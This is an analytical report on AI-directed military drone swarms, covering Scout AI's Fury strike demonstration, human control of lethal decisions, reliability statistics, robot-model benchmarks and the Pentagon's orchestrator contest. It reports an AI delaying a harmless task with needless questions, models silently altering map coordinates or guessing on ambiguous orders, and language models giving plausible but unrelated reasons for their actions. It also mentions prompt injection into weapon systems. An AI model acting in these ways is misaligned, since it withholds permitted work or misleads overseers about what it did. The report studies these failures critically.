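For a task that people can fully specify in advance, rules are better than a language model. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote a conventional script that used the same 98 tools as their language models. It passed all eight missions they gave it, faster than the models and with exact timing. A script could also run the traffic survey, including the handover between drones, and could account for the effect of wind if the programmer anticipated it.

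The language model was useful when the programmer could not know the task beforehand. In one mission, the prompt specified a flight to the nearest hospital but not its location. The models had to look up the location with a map service, fly there and return, which they did in 37 of 51 flights. In another case, a drone rejected a take-off command because its motors were already running. The model identified the problem and used a different command to get the drone into the air, although nobody had written a rule for that situation.

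Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous orders or changes of plan in mid-flight, where they expect the difference from a script to be clearest. Scout AI advertises Fury's ability to handle both. The company could measure this by running the same mission many times with a good script and with Fury, and changing something halfway through that neither the programmers nor the model had been told about. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

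## What did the human decide, and what did the software decide?

If software changes a plan during a mission, the commander has approved only the earlier version. The February mission ended in an explosion, so it matters which decisions the commander made beforehand and which the software made later. Accounts of this from Scout AI and the press seem to conflict.

Scout AI reported that the plan was approved and that an operator supervised, while TechSpot reported that no human intervened in real time. The company later called the mission "fully autonomous" in a statement carried by IC News.

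A person could have approved the plan and supervised the attack while the software performed every step after the approval, without anyone intervening. This would be the case if the commander approved a plan that already included the attack, and an operator then watched the vehicles on a screen but did not have to press anything when the drone found the truck.

This is the most likely reading, but the operator may instead have clicked a button to confirm the target just before the attack. Scout AI could call that supervision, and a reporter might not count one click as intervening. But Scout AI didn't mention such a button, and it would have had good reason to if it wanted to reassure people about human control.

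### Who made each decision

| Decision | Who made it | Do the sources say? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The commander | Yes, Scout AI does. |
| Plan | The software drafted it and the commander approved it | Yes, Scout AI does. |
| Route | Probably the software | Partly. TechSpot says that models on the vehicles commanded the drive and flight systems. Nobody says whether the approved plan included a route. |
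| Identification of the target | The software on one drone | Partly. Scout AI says a drone identified the vehicle. Nobody says whether a person confirmed it. |
| New tasks for the other vehicles | The software, with an operator supervising | Yes, Scout AI does. |
| Final attack | Apparently the software | Partly. TechSpot mentions "computational clearance". Nobody says whether a person approved the attack separately. |
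| Calling off the attack | Unknown | No. |

The most serious gaps in the sources concern the last moments of the mission. No source states whether a person confirmed from the drone's picture that it showed the right truck, or whether anyone could have stopped the drone once it began its attack.

TechSpot's "computational clearance" presumably means that software checked some conditions, such as whether the truck matched the order, and then allowed the drone to attack. TechSpot doesn't list the conditions or say which computer checked them.

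There are two hints that Fury could require a person's approval. Scout AI says the software enforces limits that include "operational authorities", and one such limit might be that only a person can release a weapon. According to TechSpot, Otis also said the software is designed to work under defined rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when its units may use force. But these rules can require approval for each attack or let a commander authorise a whole mission at once, and Otis's statement is compatible with either.

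### Approving, supervising and having no further role

Military writers often describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, people have no role after launch.

Applied Intuition, a US company that makes software for autonomous vehicles, intends to keep a human in the loop. Its British branch tested a swarm of eight vehicles in April 2026, with pilots standing by. In a real operation, AI would control such a swarm but people would decide whether to use lethal force, according to Janes.

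At the other extreme, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report about a test near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier. A Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten small drones had flown towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers.

In practice, being in the loop differs from being on it when the person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval doesn't attack, but one that the operator can only stop goes ahead. If the radio link fails, a drone that needs approval can't attack, while one that doesn't need it still can, and the operator can no longer stop it.

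The Pentagon seems to be aware of this problem. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes contest guidance that calls for realistic displays of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator looking at frozen video might otherwise believe that the stop button still works.

Even with a good link, the operator may have little time to use it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second reaches a truck 200 metres away in ten seconds. In that time the operator has to notice that the drone has picked a target, look at the picture, decide whether the target is the right one and send a command. An operator with ten drones may be looking at a different one. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this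 concern more generally at a Washington hearing in September.

People may have different amounts of control over different decisions, so one label can't describe a whole system. In Scout AI's demonstration, the commander was in the loop for the plan. For the attack, the operator was on the loop if there was a working way to stop the drone, and otherwise could only watch. Scout AI's phrase "in the loop for supervision" obscures this difference, since supervising doesn't normally involve approving each action.

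### Why approving a plan is different from approving a strike

A commander who approves a plan agrees to attack whatever fits a description, such as "the truck at the end of the track", whereas approving a strike means looking at a particular truck and agreeing to attack it.

The two decisions have the same result as long as nothing changes. But in ten minutes, a truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres, and another truck could park where it had been. Or the right truck may still be there, but with a child standing next to it. The commander's approval was reasonable when they gave it, but they might have refused it ten minutes later.

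A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia shows how much can depend on the final choice of target. Meduza (2026), summarising a *New York Times* report, says such drones are believed to work in two steps. An operator programs the drone to fly towards a place, such as a petrol station. On the approach, the drone uses its training to pick the exact target, such as propane tanks. The operator chooses the petrol station but never sees which part of it the drone will hit or who is standing there.

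In the Scout AI demonstration, approving the plan was probably almost the same as approving the strike, because the mission seems to have taken only minutes and the company had presumably cleared the ground of people. This would not be true on a battlefield with civilian traffic.

Under the law of war, attackers are also expected to cancel or suspend an attack if new information casts doubt on it, as the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* explains. A person or a machine has to notice that information.

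A commander could narrow the gap by putting conditions in the plan. The approval might expire after ten minutes, cover only one field, and lapse if a person comes near the truck. Ordinary code can reliably enforce the time limit and the boundary if the drone can determine its position. The condition about people is much harder to enforce because it depends on the drone's model recognising a person.

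### The Swarm Forge experiment

On 8 January 2026, six weeks before Scout AI released its film, US troops launched four small drones at Camp Blanding in Florida. One drone led the other three to a column of inflatable tanks, which exploded at almost the same time, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). The experiment was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project that tests ways of fighting with and against AI.

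As with Fury, the accounts of who chose the targets differ. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. In its announcement, Auterion (2026) says that the operator could assign objectives and authorise lethal force. The software handled navigation, kept the drones in formation and out of each other's way, and guided their final approach.

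Auterion's version is more specific and probably right. It is also compatible with the narrator's version if the operator picked out the tanks and the leader drone then had to find them with its camera. When DefenseScoop asked a defence official about AI, the official did not specify whether the drones had used any.

If Auterion is right, the operator in Florida approved attacks on particular tanks, which is tighter control than approving a plan to find and attack a truck. This was easier because the tanks were inflatable and couldn't move. Auterion doesn't say when the operator authorised the attack, or whether it took one authorisation or three. If the operator authorised all three strikes before take-off and the scene then changed, they would have had the same problem as Scout AI's commander.

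### The Swedish test

The software had a larger choice in a test in Sweden in January 2026. A small drone flew over a test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article, says that people set the limits of the mission and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but never took over.

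The test got wide attention only in September, when headlines played down the role of people. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes drones that need no human input and no outside communications. That is compatible with the standby pilot, because a drone can have a communications link without needing it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The software chose the target, but apparently only within an area that people had given it.

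The Swedish company Scaleout made the software. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) says that a small image-recognition model labels the objects in the camera picture. A formula then scores each object, apparently using its type, how often the drone has seen it and the model's confidence. The drone pursues the object with the highest score and can switch if a higher-scoring one appears.

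People set the weights in the formula beforehand, without seeing the vehicles, and those weights can determine which vehicle the drone attacks. In an invented example, the formula has only two factors, each scored from 0 to 1: the vehicle's value and the model's confidence that it has identified the vehicle correctly. A missile launcher scores 1.0 for value and 0.5 for confidence, while a radar vehicle scores 0.7 for value and 0.9 for confidence. If value makes up 70% of the total and confidence 30%, the launcher gets 0.85 and the radar vehicle 0.76, so the drone attacks the launcher. If the two factors count equally, the totals are 0.75 and 0.80, and the drone attacks the radar vehicle.

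Scaleout's account differs from press reports in some details. It lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as the target types, but no engineering vehicle, so the organisers may have used one as a stand-in. It also calls the aircraft an Airolit S1, while InternetUA calls it ALMA, a drone from the arms maker BAE Systems. But Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* uses the name ALMA for its demonstration at BAE's winter event, so these are probably the same test.

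Scout AI's demonstration seems to fall between the American and Swedish tests. Its commander apparently asked for an attack on a particular target, which leaves the software less to decide than giving it an area and a scoring formula does. But no source says that the commander marked the truck itself, as Auterion says its operator marked the tanks.

Weapons that choose their own targets are also older than this software. InternetUA points out that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch.

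### Should generative AI only translate orders?

Generative AI models, such as language models, produce text, pictures or other output. Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the prospect of putting such models into weapons has alarmed even some defence officials. According to unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's contest, generative AI should translate orders into digital instructions but should not control how the drones behave. OpenAI has accepted a similar limit on its part in one of the bids.

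Language models sometimes invent details and present them as reliable. If the model only translates an order, a person can check the translation against the order before any vehicle moves. If the model keeps making decisions during the flight, an invented detail can become a drone's next task before anyone has seen it.

Scout AI doesn't appear to have answered these officials directly, but its case against scripted automation is in effect a reply. It argues that the software must be able to change the plan when the situation changes. New Atlas gives the example of an order to find a red vehicle. If Fury can't see one, it could send other drones to scout and change its plan based on what they find. Software that only translated would have to go back to the commander, who might be unreachable because of jamming. The Pentagon's guidance supports Scout AI on this point because it calls for orchestrators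 that work when communications are intermittent.

Scout AI is right that plans have to change, but this doesn't show that a language model should change them. Scaleout's drone can switch targets using a formula, and a script can reroute a vehicle around an obstacle. The better argument for a language model is that it can handle surprises nobody wrote a rule for, as in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests.

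The officials' proposal also has a weakness, because it limits one kind of software rather than the decisions that cause concern. The Swedish drone chose its own target with an image-recognition model and a formula, so a ban on using generative AI for anything beyond translation would not have affected it.

It is also hard to say where translation ends. Breaking Defense quotes two sample orders from the Pentagon's guidance. One puts five craft in "echelon left", a diagonal line, and software can translate that order completely before any craft moves. The other tells the craft to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Translating that order can't settle whether an approaching boat is a threat, so a person or software must decide that later. Scout AI uses "translating" to mean all of the planning Fury does to turn a commander's objective into coordinated actions.

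A more useful rule would depend on what the software is deciding. It could steer around a fallen tree or replace a drone with a low battery without asking anyone, but a person who has seen the current picture would have to approve any attack or change of target. Under this rule, a drone without a radio link couldn't attack, which military buyers who expect jamming may find hard to accept.

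## How much does one successful demonstration prove?

How many decisions a commander can safely leave to the software depends on how often the software gets them right. If Scout AI described the filming accurately, the February film proves that Fury can find and destroy a truck. It provides almost no evidence that Fury does so reliably and, because nobody was trying to stop the drones, none that it would do so against an enemy.

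A successful demonstration is still valuable because it shows that the system can work. The parts of a complicated system often work individually but fail when combined, and Scout AI got Fury's parts to work together for a whole mission at least once.

### One success in one trial

Suppose a system succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. To judge an unbroken run of successes, statisticians usually work out how low *p* could be before such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The answer is

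$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | Lowest success rate they support |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

With one success, the bound is only 5%. A system that fails 19 times in 20 would still get through a single attempt 5% of the time, so one success can't rule it out. (For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives 83.2% instead of 86%, because it uses a stricter interval with an upper limit as well as a lower one.)

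The 5% is not an estimate of how often Fury works. The true rate was probably much higher, since Scout AI is unlikely to have put a live explosive on a drone that usually missed. But that is a guess based on the company's behaviour, and it can't be confirmed from the film.

To support a success rate of 95%, a company needs 59 trials if none fail and 93 if one fails.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the same conditions as real use. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. If Scout AI ran 59 missions against the same truck in one sunny afternoon, the results would mostly show that Fury works against that truck in those conditions.

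The 5% bound also assumes that Scout AI didn't release a film of the best of many attempts. If it did, the bound doesn't hold, because a system that works only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

### Six steps in a row

Before the damage assessment, the February mission had roughly six steps: planning, driving, launching the drones, finding the truck, reassigning the vehicles and attacking. If each step works 95% of the time, all six work about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). If each works 99% of the time, the mission succeeds about 94% of the time. For the whole mission to succeed 95% of the time, each step must work slightly more than 99.1% of the time.

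This assumes that the steps fail independently and that any failure ends the mission, which is too pessimistic for software that can revise its plan. If Fury could retry each step once with the same chance of success, each step's success rate would rise from 95% to 99.75%, and the whole mission would succeed 98.5% of the time.

But the software can retry a step only if it notices the failure and the failure is reversible. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes problems with both in simulated tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to hang mugs on pegs, it treated an overlap between handle and peg in the camera image as proof that a mug was hanging, and the mug ended up on the table. In another task, a cup tipped over, and the model set it upright and kept pouring but couldn't put the spilled liquid back.

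Fury's damage assessment could go wrong in the same way as in the mug example, since a truck behind smoke may look destroyed when it isn't. A drone that has hit the wrong truck also can't make a second attempt.

### How well general models control robots

Without success rates for Fury, the best substitute is research on other models. The results vary enormously from task to task.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The benchmarking firm set ten tasks, such as playing a toy piano and loading a dishwasher. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in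 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Someone who saw only one of these tasks would think the robot was nearly finished or useless, depending on whether they saw the piano or the laundry.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that, on real robots, the older GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed to insert a plug in all 11 trials of that task. In the task most like Fury's, navigation and search with a wheeled robot, it succeeded in 9 of 23 trials.

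*RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 84 simulated tasks, including 11 driving tasks and 4 flying tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 16 of the 84, the most of any model, but only 2 of the driving tasks and 1 of the flying tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 3 of the flying tasks. The team gave each model one attempt at each task and notes that the results therefore don't measure how reliably a model repeats a success. Scout AI's film has the same limitation and covers only one task.

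Even the best available system can fail most of the time. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first of 43 systems on a simulated test called RoboDojo, where it succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts.

These numbers are rising quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 repeats of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model was also the first to unfold a T-shirt, after earlier models had failed 143 times. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that since September, the leading model's odds of outscoring a 2024 robot model have doubled about every five weeks. If Scout AI has kept up with this progress, a film from February is a poor guide to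 what Fury can do in December.

Speed is a separate problem. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator paused whenever the model was computing, but a real truck could drive away in that time.

Most of these results probably make Fury look worse than it is. Driving along a track and flying to a point don't require handling objects, and Fury's large model doesn't steer the vehicles. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation tasks when they supervise a controller trained beforehand. Fury reportedly uses this second arrangement. *VICTR* (2026) likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as a capable planner that is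 weak at physical execution. Research on planning for several robots is therefore a better guide to the Fury Orchestrator.

### Planning for several vehicles

The published system most like Fury is *UAV-SwarmAgent*, which can send drones to look for a burning house. In simulation, its drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%). Of the 11 failures, 5 happened because the planner sent no drone near the incident and 6 because a drone flew over it without reporting it.

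The researchers counted a mission as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident. The drones sent back a median of 37 pictures per mission. In a typical search for a vehicle collision, about a quarter of the pictures showed something else. A person looking for a crash can ignore those pictures, but a drone that attacks at the first match could hit the wrong target because of any one of them.

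The simulation did not model wind, batteries or obstacles, so real missions would be harder. The researchers also set the detection thresholds on the same maps they used for the test, which probably raised the score.

*MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on a stricter test. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, wrote 1,500 simulated tasks in which drones had to search areas, patrol them or divide up targets. The planner had access only to what its drones had found, and hidden checks determined whether it had completed each task. A system with separate stages for planning, execution and checking passed 57.9% of the tasks, and a simpler agent passed 30.6%.

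A planner fails much more often when it has to infer more from the order. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, Kawabe and Takano (2026) gave household tasks to simulated teams of two to four robots with different abilities. Their system succeeded in 95% of tasks with largely separate parts, 84% of tasks with many dependent steps, and 60% of tasks where the instruction left out important details. When they replaced the layers of planners with a single planner, overall success fell from 84% to 25%. They used GPT-4o, which is now old, so a current model would presumably do better in every category.

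Close coordination is harder still. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) describes a simulated team of two scouts and two carriers that had to find objects and carry them together. A language model gave sensible orders for the search but couldn't keep the carriers synchronized, and it failed the task every time.

Scout AI's mission seems to have been fairly easy by these standards. The order was probably specific, there were few vehicles, and the drones did not have to do anything at exactly the same moment. It is reasonable to expect Fury to succeed at that mission fairly often. A vague order to ten vehicles, or an attack in which several drones have to arrive together, would be a harder test.

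### When the scene changes

Like the Soviet dogs, the models that drive and fly the vehicles can learn the test scene instead of the task. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models and variants that did well on a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, changing one thing at a time. Moving the camera or the arm's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%. Different lighting and backgrounds usually did less harm.

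Instructions also had little effect on what the models did. One model did about as well on some tasks with a blank instruction. When the instruction changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the soup anyway. A drone with the same fault would fly towards the kind of truck it had trained on, whatever truck the commander had named. A demonstration with only one truck can't detect this fault, because the drone would hit the right truck even if its orders had no effect.

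Newer models have solved part of the problem. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model's success rate falls by less than two percentage points when the lighting or background changes, but it still drops to 9.8% when the camera moves. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports some progress with real robots viewing the task from a new camera position. A new training method raised their success from 5 to 14 out of 30 on a task with a headphone stand, and reached 30 out of 30 on an easier task with a laptop lid.

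A drone's view changes as it flies, so Scout AI's recordings must already include many viewpoints, and Fury may handle a change of viewpoint much better than a robot arm with a fixed camera. The risk is greater when the company fits Fury to a new vehicle with the camera at a different height or angle. Scout AI wants Fury to run on many companies' machines, so it would have to test each one.

### Ambiguous orders and wrong targets

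A good planner should ask for clarification when an order has two meanings, but many models guess. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) classifies the mistakes models made when they wrote robot plans for requests they should have questioned. In 964 cases, the model picked one plausible object, such as the block on the right when the instruction hadn't specified which block. In 430 cases, it invented an object that wasn't there, such as a red card beside a box.

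Models given vague instructions in *VagueBench* (2026) often kept the right sequence of steps but got the place wrong. For example, a model told to wash something, without the words "in the sink", might not connect washing with the sink. The equivalent error in a strike would be carrying out a sensible plan at the wrong farm.

Larger models don't necessarily fix this. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that scale, better prompts and extra training brought only superficial gains. The models it tested are a year old, but *AgentAbstain* (2026) found similar behaviour in newer software agents. In five cases where a verb such as "finalize" had several practical meanings, no model flagged the ambiguity, though some chose the safer meaning by luck. One model also made the opposite mistake and delayed a harmless task with unnecessary questions, which would be a real drawback in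 combat.

Clearer orders make success more likely. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that succeeded in 87% to 100% of missions, depending on difficulty, when experts' templates standardised the wording. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents were more likely to succeed repeatedly after researchers clarified the instructions. Soldiers already use standard phrases on the radio to avoid misunderstandings, though a fixed format takes away some of the freedom that Scout AI is selling.

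The commander's approval of the plan should catch some misunderstandings. If the software mistakes "east track" for "west track" and shows the route on a map, an attentive commander will notice. But if the order and the plan both read "strike the truck", approval won't resolve which truck is meant, and a drone will select one later.

New Atlas' worry about invented plans also has some basis. In an early version of *UAV-SwarmAgent*, one model silently rescaled the map coordinates, which shifted every drone's route. The researchers moved coordinate scaling into fixed code. They also discard lists of objects that the model places in a suspiciously even line, because such lists are usually made up.

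Even an accurate recogniser can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone recognises the target truck 95% of the time and mistakes other vehicles for it 1% of the time. On a test range where the target is the only vehicle, it can't pick the wrong one. On a road with the target and 200 other vehicles, it would flag two wrong vehicles on average and the right one 0.95 times, so about two-thirds of its matches would be wrong. A successful demonstration on the empty range therefore wouldn't show how often the same recogniser would be wrong on the road.

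### Against an opponent

The earlier statistics are much less useful when there is an enemy. They depend on future missions resembling the tests, but an enemy looks for conditions in which the system fails and then creates them as often as possible. Even 299 successes in a row would be little evidence that the system could withstand a kind of interference nobody had tried.

Jamming is the most predictable problem. Sacra notes that Fury's on-board models should help against it, but nobody has published results showing whether they do. Losing GPS is also a separate problem from losing the radio link, because a drone without GPS has to work out its position from camera images.

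Deception may be harder to deal with because the software can appear to work perfectly. Armies have long used inflatable vehicles as decoys. The Swarm Forge drones were supposed to hit inflatable tanks, but on a battlefield, hitting one could mean that the enemy had tricked an army into wasting its drones. An enemy could also hide real vehicles or make them look civilian. If the army then loosened its targeting criteria, actual civilian vehicles would be at greater risk.

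Someone who broke into a networked weapon system could try to send false orders, corrupt the maps or steal the plan. Language models add another risk because they receive instructions and information in the same form, so text from an untrustworthy source can change what they do. The usual precautions are to verify who sent each order, restrict what each part of the system can do, and hire outside specialists to attack it before an enemy does. Scout AI doesn't appear to have published the results of any such test.

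### Horowitz's doubts and Scout AI's answer

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wants the US to adopt military AI but doubts that anyone can easily verify it. Besides competition, another argument for experiments like Scout AI's is that laboratory tests alone can't show how such software fails on rough ground.

His comparison with civilian models that fail at online shopping is weaker than it was in February, because those models have improved so much. But his point about verification doesn't depend on that comparison. As software improves, its failures become rarer and take longer to find. A system that fails once in 100 missions has a 61% chance of getting through 50 test runs without failing. And each time a company retrains its model, the earlier trials become weaker evidence, because they tested a different model.

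According to TechSpot, Scout AI answers that its safeguards follow US defence protocols and international law, including the Geneva Conventions. This describes the system's design but doesn't provide the proof Horowitz asked about. A rule against attacking civilian vehicles won't protect a civilian truck that the drone's model mistakes for a military one.

Scout AI's estimate of "at least" another year puts deployment in February 2027 at the earliest, which is now two months away. The estimate includes no latest date, and the company doesn't appear to have said what success rate the software must reach before it counts as ready.

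### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would start with a written definition of success, and the company would then report every run, including failures. People outside the company would choose the terrain, the vehicles and the orders, and reveal them shortly before each run. They would also judge the result from the ground, since the run also tests the software's own damage assessment. The Pentagon's contest for orchestrators is an obvious opportunity to run such a test.

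The number of runs needed depends on the question. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that ten trials of a system that works half the time leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials for each task. If Fury succeeded in 97 of 100 runs, that would support a success rate of at least 92%. Comparing two systems takes more runs, about 356 for each system to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, according to *Physical AI*.

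Hundreds of live strikes would be expensive, but most runs could use dummy charges. Testers could also learn more from each run by scoring how far the mission got. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores took 18 with graded ones. Engineers could also use scores for each step to see whether the planning, the driving or the recognition needed work.

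Some test runs should contain no legitimate target, so that the drones should return without attacking. Others should include similar trucks, ambiguous orders and a person who walks up to the target after the commander has approved the plan. The test report should list wrong attacks separately from missed targets, because a wrong attack may kill people, whereas a missed truck means losing a drone. Showing with 95% confidence that Fury attacks wrongly in fewer than 1% of such runs would take about 299 runs without a wrong attack.

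The report should also count every time a person took over or stopped a vehicle. A system that succeeds in 95 of 100 runs without help is very different from one that needs 40 interventions to do so, though film of a demonstration could look the same for both.

Finally, a separate team should try to defeat Fury with jamming, decoys and hacking, over several rounds so that the team can learn from its failures. A table of its own should show the team's results for each round, because an average would hide whether the team was improving.

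## Why does the Pentagon want this software, and who else is building it?

The Pentagon's contest for orchestrators could produce some of this evidence, because companies must pass each round of trials to reach the next. The Pentagon wants the software because it is buying tens of thousands of drones, and current methods require a trained person to fly each one.

### One operator for each drone

Operators must steer drones by remote control for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense, so flying more drones requires more soldiers to operate them. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* calls this a bigger problem than the slow purchasing the Pentagon has been trying to fix. Ukrainian units fly their drones one at a time, but American commanders can't spare the troops to do the same.

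Bigger purchases make the shortage worse. Replicator, a Biden-era programme to supply thousands of small autonomous drones, missed an important delivery goal in August 2025. By September 2026, the Pentagon was planning to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a single competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

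Suppose a company of 120 soldiers wants to keep 20 drones in the air day and night, with operators working eight-hour shifts. If each drone needs its own operator, the company needs 60 operators, which is half its soldiers. If one operator can direct ten drones, it needs six. The company would still need people to charge, launch and repair the drones, so the real saving would be smaller.

The saving also depends on how often the drones need a decision from a person. If each drone needs the operator's attention for 30 seconds in every ten minutes, ten drones would take up half of the operator's time and twenty would take up all of it. Even with ten, two or more drones would need a decision at the same moment about 9% of the time if their requests were unrelated. During an attack, when delays matter most, the requests would probably come together.

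The staffing argument therefore conflicts with human control, because the more decisions a military reserves for people, the fewer drones each person can handle. In *Team Players*, Strachan similarly expects human attention to become a tighter limit on naval fleets than access to data.

The US military has long worked on coordinating groups of autonomous vehicles and on talking to robots. Defense One reports that about a dozen autonomous boats carried out very simple manoeuvres in the Navy's SWARM trials, and that the Navy's LOCUST drones flew choreographed ones. The Army developed a system called JUDI that let soldiers and robots converse, using older statistical methods to work out what the soldiers meant. The new contest is for software that both understands ordinary speech and coordinates a fleet whose movements have not been choreographed.

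### The AVO Challenge

DIU launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) Challenge on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a part of US Special Operations Command that continues some of Replicator's work. The challenge offers up to $100 million, which the government expects to divide among several awards.

Companies had 12 days to apply, until 25 January. Those the Pentagon chose had to be ready for testing within 10 days of being told. Three weeks is too short to build an orchestrator from nothing, so the timetable favoured companies that already had one or most of its parts.

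The contest is a series of increasingly difficult "sprints". A company that fails a sprint is out, and no new company can join once the first sprint has begun. Emil Michael, then DIU's acting director, promised that companies that performed well would go straight on to further contracts to supply the software at scale. Those contracts could eventually be worth more than the prize money.

The contest has five phases, which the Pentagon planned to complete in six months, Manson reported for Bloomberg. The first involves only software, and real vehicles come later. A later phase covers "target-related awareness and sharing", which presumably means vehicles look for possible targets and tell each other what they find. The last is "launch to termination".

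Bloomberg doesn't explain that phrase, which could just mean the end of a flight. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes it to mean attacking a target. That reading is more likely, since DIU's acting deputy director, Michael Dodd, said at the launch that the software would affect the "lethality" of autonomous systems.

Starting with software is sensible because a planner's mistakes in simulation don't damage real boats. Michael also promised that companies would work beside military operators and prove their products in an operational environment, which is better than letting them choose their own test site. But DIU's launch announcement doesn't give the pass mark for a sprint or the number of runs a company must complete. If one successful run is enough, the winners will have shown little more about reliability than Scout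 AI did.

### What the software has to do

The first requirement is that people can give orders in plain language. DIU asks for voice, text and touch input. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the head of DAWG, wants operators to describe the desired effects and any constraints, timing and priorities, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

Strachan quotes one of DIU's examples: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." The order combines an effect (shadow the vessel) with two constraints (the distance and the radar). To carry it out, the software has to know which vessel the operator means and where the radars are. The order also doesn't specify which constraint takes priority if staying 20 kilometres from the vessel would mean exposure to radar.

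Breaking Defense wrote in January that voice control would probably be the hardest part, because AI was worse at speech than at text. Soldiers would want it anyway, because in combat they need their hands for their weapons and their eyes for the surroundings.

The second requirement is that the software work with any vehicle, regardless of who made it or whether it flies, drives or floats. This matters more as the Pentagon buys from more manufacturers. If every type of drone had its own control system, operators would need separate training for each and couldn't easily combine drones from two makers in one mission. Common software would also help the Pentagon change suppliers later.

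The software must also cope with radio links that come and go. DIU warned companies that it may "eventually" have to run without access to the cloud. The word "eventually" suggests that they could rely on a distant server in the early sprints. Without the cloud, companies would have to either use a smaller, weaker planner or run an orchestrator as large as the one Scout AI reportedly uses on a powerful computer close to the fighting, which someone would have to carry, power and protect.

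Finally, the display must accurately show what the operator still controls, to prevent the false assumptions that the contest guidance warns about. For example, it might show that a boat last made contact 40 seconds ago and will hold its position for another ten minutes before returning.

Donovan set a higher standard when he said that the human must "always" understand what the system is doing and why. Nobody can meet that standard while the link is down. The operator can know the boat's instructions and predict what it will do, but can't know whether it has since met something unexpected. Knowing why is also difficult with a language model, which can write a plausible reason for an action even if that reason had nothing to do with it.

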